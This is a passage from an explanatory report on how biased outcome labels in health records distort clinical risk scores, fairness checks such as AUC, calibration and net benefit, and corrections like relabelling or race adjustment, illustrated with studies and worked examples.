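Chang and colleagues also looked at about 418,000 admissions of Black and White patients to a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This comparison did not adjust for differences in age or illness.

In a later study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White patients' visits to the emergency departments of the Boston hospital and a second hospital in Michigan. They matched each visit by a Black patient with one by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). The matched sample had 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

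| Test, Boston hospital | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel, after matching | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Matching removed most of the difference in blood count testing. The remaining differences were similar in Michigan and persisted when the researchers left out the triage score, which could itself be biased. In both hospitals, however, Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for damage to the heart muscle.

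These gaps are small, although the blood culture rate was about 8% lower for Black patients in relative terms. The study also can't show who needed a test, so some of the tests White patients had may have been unnecessary. Everyone in the study had reached a hospital, and differences in testing could well be larger among people who have to arrange an appointment first.

### Learning only from people who had the test

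The harm these labels do is hard to measure because nobody knows which untested patients were ill. To get around this, Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, used the records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, and treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true. They then hid some of the results to mimic various biased testing policies. One of the models trained on the altered labels, using data from only one racial group, typically ranked patients worse than chance.

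In one experiment on fully simulated data, a quarter of people had a test for a disease, and the group with half as much disease was twice as likely to get one. A model that treated untested people as healthy ranked a sick person above a healthy one 66% of the time. A model trained only on tested people did so 82% of the time.

Leaving out untested people worked less well with the sepsis records. Chang and Wiens suggest this was because generalising from tested patients to untested ones was harder in those records. Their own method, which estimates the missing labels, did better.

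*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates a further danger with models that look for acute coronary syndrome in electrocardiograms (ECGs). A doctor may test a patient with a normal-looking ECG if something else about the patient is worrying. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with a high risk of disease. A model trained on these patients may learn this pattern and apply it to untested people, for whom it is false.

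### Do models of whole populations escape the problem?

Some researchers now train one large model on entire medical histories instead of building a separate model for each disease. University College London and King's College London developed an English example called Foresight. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, it uses data from about 57 million people, with identifying details removed. DESIblitz reports that the training data contained 10 billion health events from 2018 to 2023.

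Foresight learns to predict the next event in a person's medical history, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*). Its data come close to completeness of people and go some way towards completeness of contacts, as defined earlier. Combining records from across the country should correct many of the false zeros that arise when a diagnosis is recorded in another clinic's system, but not those that arise because nobody made the diagnosis.

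A large model might still detect some undiagnosed illness from indirect evidence. Repeated chest infections, a prescription for water tablets or a note about swollen ankles could suggest heart failure in someone whose record has no code for it. This should help people who see doctors but don't get the right diagnosis, such as some of the South Asian patients with breathlessness. It would do little for patient B, whose record for the year contains only one vaccination.

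The problem with labels also arises in the training task, because a model trained to predict the next recorded event learns what the health service is likely to record. It might correctly predict another heart failure prescription for patient A and another vaccination for patient B.

More detailed histories could make this worse, because they probably reveal more about who has poor access. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) found much the same pattern in medical images as Ceccon and colleagues did when they flipped labels. Changing 25% of one group's positive labels to negative significantly reduced accuracy only where the images revealed a lot about who belonged to that group.

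Large American models have the same problem, and their records are often more scattered. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) mentions Med-BERT, which was trained on the records of 28 million patients. Zheng warns, without measuring the effect, that training directly on raw records risks building their gaps into a model that many later tools will rely on. Zheng also cites a review of 84 models of this kind, which concluded that most evaluations gave little insight into how useful the models would be to health systems.

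Evidence about Foresight may be slow to arrive. An early version, described in *Foresight* (2022), forecast disorders for 34 invented patients, and five clinicians judged 97% of its top forecasts relevant. The clinicians were judging whether the forecasts made sense, so the test did not show whether they missed illness in real people. In June 2025, the professional body for GPs objected to the national version because it used patient data intended for Covid research (RCGP, 2025). NHS England then paused the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. NHS England's case study still listed Foresight as paused in mid-2026.

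It is unclear how well Foresight works for different ethnic groups or for people in deprived areas.

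## Which checks reveal the error, and which miss it?

Analysts normally check a risk score against later health records. If those records miss more illness in one group than in another, the check misses it too, and a model that ranks that group too low can pass. To reveal the error, analysts need evidence about illness that does not come from records of care.

### Four checks on one invented model

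Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, 100 of whom have heart failure. Over the next year, doctors diagnose 60 of the 100 in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B, and this diagnosis is the label. A model flags 75 people in group A and 50 in group B. In both groups it flags 80% of the people who are later diagnosed and 10% of those who have heart failure but go undiagnosed that year.

| Check | Formula | A, by records | B, by records | A, by true illness | B, by true illness |
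|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ everyone | 96.1% | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| Calibration among people flagged | flagged cases ÷ everyone flagged | 64% | 64% | 69% | 76% |
| Sensitivity | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 80% | 80% | 52% | 38% |
| Selection rate | everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 7.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

The model finds 52 of the 100 people with heart failure in group A but only 38 of the 100 in group B. Checking it against the records misses this gap, because by that measure it appears to work equally well for both groups, or slightly better for group B.

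Accuracy is higher for group B because that group has more undiagnosed people whom the model fails to flag, and each of them counts as a correct decision. Researchers more often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. AUC has the same fault, since undiagnosed people count as non-cases.

Another weakness of calculating the AUC separately for each group is that it never compares a person in group A with a person in group B. If a model halved every score in group B, that group's AUC would not change. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes versions of the AUC that do compare people across groups. When applied to PREVENT, a set of US equations for cardiovascular risk, these versions revealed differences that the within-group AUCs had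 missed. However, they still use the recorded outcome to determine who counts as a case.

A model can be perfectly calibrated for use of care in each group and still understate need, as patients A and B showed earlier. The table gives a coarser measure of calibration, the share of flagged people who are cases. When cases are defined by true illness, this share is higher in group B, because people in group B have to be more clearly ill before the model flags them.

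Sensitivity is equal by the records only because the calculation leaves out everyone whose heart failure nobody diagnosed.

The selection rate does not use the label, so a biased label cannot distort it, and it shows a real difference between the groups. But to judge whether that difference is fair, an analyst has to know how ill each group is. According to the records, 6% of group A and 4% of group B have heart failure, which is the same ratio as the selection rates of 7.5% and 5%, so the gap would look justified.

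Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined how easily flaws in the data could overturn comparisons between groups in 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. Comparisons of how often a prediction turns out to be right were the most fragile. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust because they don't use outcomes, but for the same reason they reveal little about need.

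### Unequal rates do not prove an error

Sensitivity and selection rates can differ between groups even when the label is sound and the model estimates risk correctly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this with the version of their diabetes model that included race and ethnicity and used blood tests in its label. When screening was recommended above a 1.5% risk, the model selected 76% of White people, 88% of Black people, 90% of Hispanic people and 93% of Asian people. Among people with diabetes, it missed 1.7% of White people and less than 0.1% of Asian people.

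These gaps arise because more White people have a risk close to or below the threshold. To select 85% of every group, a service would have to screen White people with a risk of about 1%, who are likely to lose more than they gain from a test, and turn away Asian people with a risk of up to about 2.5%.

With a biased label, unequal error rates are even harder to interpret. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, checked three well-known models, one in two versions, on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The models predict whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. In Maryland, the LACE index, one of the three, missed 72% of readmissions among White patients and 63% among Black patients. Among patients who did not return, it gave false alarms for 11% of White patients and 16%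 of Black patients.

The Black patients had more long-term illness and longer hospital stays, even though a reader could take these figures to mean that hospitals are neglecting White patients and wasting help on Black patients. Wang and colleagues suggest that some patients counted as false alarms needed to return to hospital but did not, and that some of the White patients' readmissions reflected heavier use of care rather than higher risk.

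The study could not test this explanation, and a simpler one may account for much of the pattern. LACE classed 18.6% of Black patients' discharges as high-risk, compared with 12.9% of White patients'. Flagging more of a group tends to reduce missed cases and increase false alarms whether or not the label is biased, so error rates alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Equal error rates are not a safe goal either. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), training methods that equalised error rates did so by making the models worse for every group. The researchers also warn that the test labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, were often wrong.

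### One diabetes model, two answers

The result of a check depends on the label, and the clearest example is the model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on doctors' diagnoses. Its scores were too low for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

A model like this can be well calibrated for diagnoses in every group, so an analyst with only medical records would probably approve it. The researchers instead compared its scores with a better measure, which counted people as having diabetes if they had either a positive blood test or a diagnosis. The measure includes diagnoses because treatment can bring a person's blood sugar back to normal. The researchers graph the shortfall but do not give its size for each group.

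A hypothetical example shows how underdiagnosis affects screening. Suppose that 2% of people of a certain age and weight have diabetes in each of two groups, but doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second. A model trained on diagnoses will estimate their risk at 1.6% and 1.2%. If the threshold for testing is 1.5%, only the first group will be offered a test, even though the second has more undiagnosed diabetes.

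Calibration by group uses the same formula whatever the label, but its usefulness depends on whether the label is sound. It revealed the fault in the researchers' other model, which used the better label but left out race and ethnicity.

### Measures that depend less on seeking care

A population survey with blood tests is probably the best available check, because it includes people who have not seen a doctor for years. A health service could calculate risk scores for the participants and check whether people with the same score are equally ill in each group. It would need permission to link the survey to health records, and enough participants from each group. If 10% of a group has a disease, an estimate from a sample of 300 people could be wrong by more than three percentage points, and splitting the sample by score makes the estimates less precise. People can also refuse to take part,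 and those who avoid doctors may well avoid surveys too.

An analyst can also compare death rates between groups among people of the same age and score, since officials register nearly all deaths, including those of people who never sought care. But deaths are rare among younger people, and many disabling conditions seldom kill. Poor care also raises death rates, so a group with a higher death rate at the same score may have been equally ill at first and then had worse treatment. That could still justify offering its members more help, but it doesn't prove that the score understated how ill they were. People who emigrate and die abroad may also be recorded as still alive.

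Self-reported health is cheaper to collect, and in the All of Us surveys it revealed conditions missing from the records. Questions about symptoms and everyday tasks should find more undiagnosed illness than questions about diagnoses. Answers to a general question such as "How is your health?" are harder to compare, because groups may differ in what they mean by "good".

Analysts who have no survey can use test results from medical records, as the US care-management audit did. But these results exist only for people who were tested. If a group contains many ill people who never see a doctor, the results will make the group look healthier than it is, and analysts will underestimate the gap.

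The error can also go the other way. Suppose 1,000 people in each group have the same risk score. In group A, 900 have had a blood test, and 180 of them (20%) have high blood sugar. In group B, 600 have had the test, and 150 of them (25%) have high blood sugar. The gap among those tested is five percentage points.

If 35% of the 400 untested people in group B have high blood sugar, the group's true rate is 29%. But doctors may test people in group B only when they are obviously unwell. If 10% of the untested people have high blood sugar, the true rate is 19%. Assuming that untested people in group A resemble the tested ones, group B's true rate is nine points higher than group A's in the first case and slightly lower in the second.

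The measured gap seems more likely to be too small where the main obstacle is getting to see a doctor, and too large where doctors are slower to test one group. Comparing the groups' testing rates at each score would show how serious the concern is. Testing a random sample of the untested people would largely resolve whether the gap is too small or too large.

### How wrong would the labels have to be?

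If nobody can measure illness independently, analysts can still calculate how much hidden illness would be needed to change their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and is unrelated to a model's sensitivity. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a version for criminal justice, where the label is usually a new arrest and the outcome that matters is a new offence.

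The method's main input is α (alpha), the share of a group who are true cases but are labelled as non-cases. It also needs the usual counts of flagged and unflagged people with and without a positive label. In its simplest form, the method assumes that everyone with a positive label is a true case and that one of the two groups has no such hidden cases, though the second assumption can be dropped.

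Let *F* be the number of recorded cases the model flags, *M* the number it misses, and *H* the number of hidden cases, which is α times the size of the group. True sensitivity must then lie between

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M* + *H*) and (*F* + *H*) ÷ (*F* + *M* + *H*).

The lower limit applies if the model flags none of the hidden cases, and the upper limit if it flags all of them.

In the heart failure example, α is 0.04 for group A and 0.06 for group B. For group B, *F* is 32, *M* is 8 and *H* is 60, so the lower limit is 32%. The model flagged only 18 people in group B without a diagnosis, so it flagged at most 18 hidden cases, and the upper limit is 50%. The same calculation for group A gives a range of 48% to 75%. The ranges barely overlap, so an analyst who knew only α could tell that the matching figures of 80% were wrong and that the model very probably works better for group A.

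Real data can give much less precise answers. In the COMPAS data on US defendants, the AUC was about 0.69 for both Black and White defendants. If 5% of White defendants had committed new offences without being arrested, the true AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, it could be anywhere from 0.51 (hardly better than chance) to 0.84.

A small number of hidden cases can change the result of a calibration check. COMPAS appeared well calibrated by race, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it could fail the check if 20 White defendants with a score of 8 out of 10 had reoffended undetected. In data from Pennsylvania, a different score seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk, but this apparent error would disappear if 6.9% of the White offenders who reoffended had avoided arrest.

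Fawkes and colleagues extended the method to data with several faults at once. In one income dataset, if up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing, the gap in error rates between groups could reach its maximum.

Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges. If doctors miss cases at random within each group, the recorded cases are a fair sample of all cases, and the sensitivity calculated from them is correct. But patient B's case was not missed at random, because B has no diagnosis and a low risk score for the same reason. Analysts who assume random misses will get a precise estimate of sensitivity that is probably too high.

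The method cannot estimate α, which has to come from outside the records, for example from a survey that tests people for undiagnosed disease. Even a rough range for each group would show whether a reassuring result could still hold with a realistic amount of missed illness.

### The audit of Scotland's admissions score

*Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (2024) examines SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions. Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, some of whom worked at Public Health Scotland, took the scores of about 4.3 million people as of 1 May 2016 and checked who had an emergency admission or died within the following year. They then compared groups defined by age, sex, deprivation, ethnicity, and whether people lived in a town or on an island.

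| Group | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,286,000 | 0.77 |
| Aged 65 or over | 884,000 | 0.76 |
| Aged 25 or under | 1,100,000 | 0.71 |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 923,000 | 0.77 |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 803,000 | 0.77 |
| White | 2,862,000 | 0.71 |
| Non-White | 933,000 | 0.70 |
| Mainland | 4,204,000 | 0.77 |
| Islands | 80,000 | 0.78 |

The score was generally well calibrated in all the groups, with the largest departures by age and ethnicity. The false omission rate, which is the share of people below a threshold who were admitted or died, was higher in urban areas than in rural ones, by about one percentage point at most, and higher on the mainland than on the islands. False alarms were more common among rural, island and non-White people, and those in the least deprived areas.

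Thoma and colleagues conclude that these differences "do not indicate a problem with the score itself". They prove that, with a well-calibrated score and a fixed number of places, using the same threshold for everyone finds the most future admissions. That is correct if the aim is to find people who will be admitted, but it does not show that people with the same score are equally ill.

If rural and island residents have fewer admissions than their scores predict, they may be healthier, or they may stay at home because the hospital is far away. Counting deaths as well as admissions helps a little, but the audit had no separate measure of illness that could show which explanation is right.

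The results by ethnicity are weaker still. Ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, who were on average about 20 years older than the rest. This may be why the AUC for both ethnic groups is well below the overall figure. The audit also classed 21.8% of people, and 29% of islanders, as non-White, whereas the national figure in Scotland's 2011 census was about 4%. Many people in the non-White group were therefore probably misclassified, so the comparison is weak evidence about minoritised groups in Scotland.

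The audit could not include people without a score. SPARRA covers about 80% of the population, and adults under 75 get a score only if they have had some previous contact with the health service. Its features come from hospital records, prescriptions and lists of long-term conditions, so somebody like patient B might have no score. The researchers also did not study what GPs did with the scores, and they say they cannot identify disadvantaged groups or unfair provision of care.

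### Counting benefit instead of errors

No agreed set of fairness measures exists for medicine. A 2026 review in The Lancet Digital Health by Matos and colleagues, described in *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, found the existing ones fragmented and poorly validated. One alternative is to estimate how much good a model does for each group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, start from a standard formula:

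net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)) ÷ number of people

Here *t* is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Treating everyone whose risk is above 15% implies that one unnecessary treatment does about 0.18 times (15 ÷ 85) as much harm as one necessary treatment does good.

If nobody gets treatment, this formula gives zero for every group, even if one group has far more disease. The researchers therefore add the health that each group starts with:

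subgroup net benefit = 1 − share with the disease + λ × net benefit

where λ (lambda) is how well the treatment works, from 0 for useless to 1 for a complete cure. A group with no disease and no unnecessary treatment scores 1.

They tried this on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large volunteer study, using models that predicted type 2 diabetes within five years. They assumed that people above a 15% risk would join a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

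| Policy | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 9,801 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Model that includes ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

The model helped all three groups and narrowed the gap between White and Asian people from 421 to 373. Leaving out ethnicity reduced the benefit to Asian people by 32. Enrolling a random 5% of people would also seem like progress if judged only by the gap. It narrowed the gap by 25, but only because the unnecessary treatment harmed White people more than Asian people.

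The method also shows what a service gives up when places are scarce. In a second example, on lung cancer screening, the researchers capped scans at 3% of people. Setting different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else could change the benefit to the most deprived by 4.2 per 10,000, but the benefit to the whole population by only 0.8 per 10,000.

Subgroup net benefit is easier to connect to patients' health than a gap in error rates, but it depends on the label at least as much. True positives, false positives and the share of people with the disease all come from recorded outcomes. An undiagnosed person counts as healthy, so a group whose illness doctors often miss appears to need less help than it does. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for measurement error that differs between groups.

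In the heart failure example, with a threshold of 10% and a treatment that is half effective, the records give a subgroup net benefit of about 963 per 1,000 people for group A and 975 for group B, so group B seems better off. With the true numbers of cases, the same formula gives 925 for group A and 918 for group B.

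## What corrections are there, and what does each assume?

When blood tests or another outside measure of illness show that a score is too low for one group, developers have four main ways to correct it. They can change the label, remove some features, add ethnicity or access as a feature, or estimate the illness that the records miss. Each depends on assumptions that records of care cannot confirm on their own, and a correction that works for one fault can make another worse.

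### Choosing a better label

The most direct correction is to train the model to predict something closer to what its users want to know. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that a model trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely. They consider this problem harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The US care-management algorithm, for example, predicted cost (A) when its users wanted to know health need (B).

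*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the argument into a procedure for health organisations. Staff first write down the "ideal target", which is what the model should predict given the decision it supports. They then find out the "actual target", which is the variable it predicts. In the playbook's example, the head of a team calls its software a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers "risk". The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts total medical spending over the next year, but the team was using it to find patients whose health was likely to get worse.

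The playbook draws on one team's work with dozens of organisations. The team found far more models with the wrong target than models that had the right target but failed for underserved groups. This was not a survey, and the organisations may not be typical.

Few datasets contain the ideal target, so developers must usually choose between proxies. How well a proxy ranks patients depends most on how much its error differs between groups. For example, a label that captured half of everyone's need would rank people better than one that captured all of group A's need and three quarters of group B's.

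A new label can help even if it is imperfect. In the earlier example, the programme admitted people with a score of £7,000, so a person in group B needed £9,333 of care to qualify. If a new label missed only 10% of group B's need instead of 25%, that person would qualify with a need of about £7,778. The gap between the groups would shrink from £2,333 to £778.

Labels probably depend less on access to care when fewer people have to act before a value is recorded. Costs and diagnoses are recorded only after several steps. A blood pressure reading requires only a clinic visit, and a reading taken in a survey of randomly chosen households doesn't require one.

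But even the most reliable measurement may be too narrow. Blood pressure, for example, is a poor guide to who has depression or struggles to wash and dress. A combined index covers more, but someone has to decide how much each part counts. One such index cut the excess illness among Black patients by 84% in the manufacturer's data.

Some statistical tools can help developers compare labels before they train a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested one such measure, AEquity, on Black and White patients. Among patients classed as high-risk by predicted total cost, the two groups differed by 0.47 on this measure. Among those classed as high-risk by predicted chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, however. A tool like this can also compare only labels that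 somebody has already thought of.

People who buy or reuse a dataset also need to know where its labels came from. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that those who document datasets explain who chose the labels and how, and highlight any labels at high risk of bias. It gives the cost of care, used to estimate need, as an example of a proxy.

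Changing the label has two main weaknesses. Most of the better labels in routine data are still diagnoses, which miss people like patient B. Also, when the number of places is fixed, anyone who gains a place takes it from someone else. Obermeyer and colleagues write in the playbook that retrained algorithms "work better, for everyone", but that cannot then be true of every patient. It is a fair claim about the programme's purpose if the new patients are sicker than those they replace.

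If no recorded variable comes close to the ideal target, the playbook advises collecting new data and, if that fails, suspending or abandoning the algorithm. A full survey may cost too much, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that measuring the true outcome in a small part of the population still helps. A survey of 5,000 people would include about 500 with a disease that affects one in ten. That may be too few to train a model with hundreds of features, but it could be enough to show which of several existing models finds the most illness.

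### Removing features that mainly reflect access

A developer who can't replace a biased label can still choose which features to use. The theorem mentioned earlier, which shows that extra features can make predictions worse, also gives a rule for which features to leave out.

Suppose a model already uses some features, and a developer is considering another. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare the average squared error for the *true* outcome with and without the new feature. In simplified notation, their result is

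change in error = *V* − 2*C*

*V* is the amount by which the new feature reduces the model's error for the *proxy*. It is never negative, because extra information cannot make the best possible prediction of the proxy worse. *C* is the covariance between the larger model's score and the true outcome among people who are alike on the other features. It is negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If *C* is zero or negative, any new feature that changes the scores increases the error for the true outcome.

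A simpler rule applies to a single new feature in a linear model. The developer should drop the feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical group of patients, everyone made six visits to a doctor last year. Half live near the clinic, need six visits a year and will make six next year. The other half live far away and need eight visits but will make only five, because six was unusually many for them. A model without data on where people live predicts 5.5 visits for everyone. Its predictions fall short of need by 0.5 visits for people nearby and 2.5 for those far away, an average squared error of 3.25. If the developer adds distance to the clinic, the model correctly predicts six visits for people nearby and five for those far away. But its average squared error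 for need rises to 4.5, and it now ranks the people with greater need below the others.

In this example, *V* is 0.25 and *C* is −0.5, so the formula gives the same increase of 1.25.

The formula also implies that a feature can make estimates of need worse even when it moves predicted use and true need in the same direction. If it adds two visits to predicted use but less than one to true need, a linear model will estimate need better without it. The opposite-direction rule therefore identifies only some of the harmful features.

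Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on health data, using the artificial dataset released with the audit of the US care-management algorithm. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger one had 150 predictors, including age, sex, race and past spending. The smaller one had 128, all describing current health. For each model, they then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year.

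The smaller model found more of these high-need patients, and selected more Black patients, at every programme size tested. Both models used the same biased label, so developers may be able to improve a score even if they can't replace the label.

The test was quite favourable to the smaller model, though. Its predictors described patients' health, and the researchers judged it by the number of conditions in the next year's records. As in the manufacturer's experiment, undiagnosed illness was missing from both the predictors and those records. The researchers also removed demographic features and past spending together, so the comparison does not show which of them had made the larger model worse.

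The main difficulty in applying the rule is that developers can calculate how a feature relates to the proxy but usually have to assume how it relates to need, the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, using real records of later arrests and simulated records of later offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, but including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. It was impossible to tell from the arrest records which was true.

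The same question often comes up with health data. For example, a developer who removes earlier emergency visits from a model's inputs could lose one of the few signs of illness in a sparse record. Removing a feature also doesn't restore need that is missing from the data. In the example above, people who live far away need eight visits, but the better of the two models still predicts 5.5.

### Adding ethnicity to correct an unreliable feature

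If the label is sound but one of the features is less reliable in some groups, adding group membership to the model can help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines this using family history of colorectal cancer. Doctors use family history to decide who needs earlier or more frequent screening, but previous studies had found that White patients knew their family history better and had it recorded more often.

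The data came from 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited at community health centres in the south-eastern United States. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample. They were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know whether they had one. Yet a slightly higher proportion of them developed the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

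Among White participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing colorectal cancer. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98, so family history made practically no difference.

The researchers then built two models from the features in a US government risk tool. One left out race and gave family history the same weight for everyone, an odds ratio of 1.26. The other included race and let the weight of family history differ between groups, which produced odds ratios of 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. It also estimated that Black participants with no known family history had 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants.

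The model without race as an input underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration for both groups. It also raised the proportion of Black participants in the top-scoring half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's ability to rank people by risk hardly changed, with its AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613, which is still not much better than chance.

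Unreported family history probably explains only a small part of the 38% difference in odds. If one in ten of the Black participants who reported no family history really had one, and it raised their risk by 80%, the average risk in this group would be only 8% higher. Under-reporting also doesn't easily explain why Black participants who did report a family history had no extra risk. Some of them may have been mistaken about which cancer a relative had, or the result may be due to chance.

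Zink and colleagues acknowledge that differences in screening, access to care and environment probably contributed to the higher odds. They also got similar results after adjusting for income, education and insurance, and after defining family history and cancer in other ways. The study is good evidence that adding race improved this model, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from correcting for problems in the family history data.

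A second cancer study had more mixed results. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) followed 4,230 patients of a Californian health organisation after surgery. They compared a model that left out race and ethnicity with one that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. Both models flagged patients whose risk of recurrence within three years was above 5%.

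The table shows the effect of adding race and ethnicity. It gives missed recurrences as a share of patients whose cancer returned, false alarms as a share of those whose cancer did not, and net benefit as a percentage of the maximum any model could achieve.

| Group | Missed recurrences | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% to 7.9% | 69.1% to 64.1% | 62.7% to 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% to 7.0% | 65.0% to 74.9% | 72.5% to 70.9% |
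| Hispanic | 12.0% to 9.2% | 70.0% to 75.7% | 65.2% to 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% to 1.6% | 64.4% to 81.9% | 65.7% to 67.5% |

Adding race and ethnicity reduced missed recurrences in every minoritised group but also increased false alarms. Calibration improved greatly for Black patients, but net benefit fell slightly. Some of these changes involve very few people. About 76 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the fall in the share missed, from 8.3% to 7.0%, amounts to roughly one patient.

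The researchers also built a separate model for each group. These models ranked patients less accurately in every group, probably because the smaller groups had too few recurrences to learn from.

### The case for removing race

Many doctors and researchers want to take race out of clinical algorithms, and some older adjustments did clear harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula for kidney function that raised the result for Black patients by about 16%. Its developers assumed that Black Americans had more muscle, which affects the blood test. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and made it harder for them to qualify for a transplant.

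Lung function tests had a similar problem. A 1974 study of asbestos workers found that Black workers' lung function was 13% lower than White workers', but it did not properly account for the workers' social and environmental conditions. Manufacturers built versions of this difference into testing equipment around the world. A Black patient with damaged lungs could then get a normal result, because the machine compared them with a lower standard.

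In both cases the adjustment treated a group's average as healthy for that group. If poor housing, pollution or past neglect had lowered the average, the adjustment hid the damage.

Removing race can also have mixed effects. In 2023, the European and American societies for lung medicine endorsed equations that don't use it. According to studies reviewed by Horsfall and colleagues, the change should shorten the wait for a lung transplant by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates, and double the number of Black adults who qualify for disability payments. But it may also disqualify more Black adults from jobs such as firefighting. In a study of hypothetical patients, American surgeons would refer 53% of Black patients for lung cancer surgery when using the new equations, down from 79%.

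A 2024 review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race from a model depend on the clinical context. A panel of 14 experts and stakeholders advised against removing it before studying the effects.

Another reason to be cautious about adding a term for ethnicity is that it changes the score of everyone in a category, so it can't distinguish a patient with poor access to care from a neighbour of the same ethnicity who sees a doctor whenever necessary.

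### Why the same adjustment helps with one fault and worsens another

Suppose that groups A and B are equal in size, and that their members look identical to a model that does not use group membership. The true risk of a disease is 8% in group A and 10% in group B. Doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in group A and 60% of those in group B.

| Label and features | Score in group A | Score in group B |
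|---|---|---|
| True disease, group left out | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| True disease, group included | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Recorded diagnosis, group left out | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Recorded diagnosis, group included | 6.4% | 6.0% |

Adding group as a predictor corrects both scores when the label is true disease, but when the label is diagnosis, it ranks the sicker group last because people in group B are less likely to be diagnosed. Group B has 25% more disease, but doctors are 25% less likely to detect it, so its diagnosis rate is about 94% of the other group's (1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94).

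This explains much of the dispute over race adjustment. In the colorectal cancer study, the label came from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and probably captured most cases in both groups. Cost and GP diagnoses of diabetes are much less reliable labels, and adding ethnicity to a model trained on either could lower the scores of the people the change is supposed to help. Zink and colleagues give the same warning about biased labels.

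Similarly, a feature that describes access directly, such as insurance or distance from a clinic, can help a model interpret a sparse record if the label is accurate. In the All of Us study, though, such features helped much less than asking people which conditions they had.

A developer might try to correct for this by including group membership during training and then scoring everyone as if they belonged to group A. In the example, this would give everybody a score of 6.4%. Group B's poorer access would no longer lower its scores, but the model would also ignore its higher rate of disease. Separating the two effects requires estimating how much illness doctors miss.

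### Using outside estimates of undiagnosed illness

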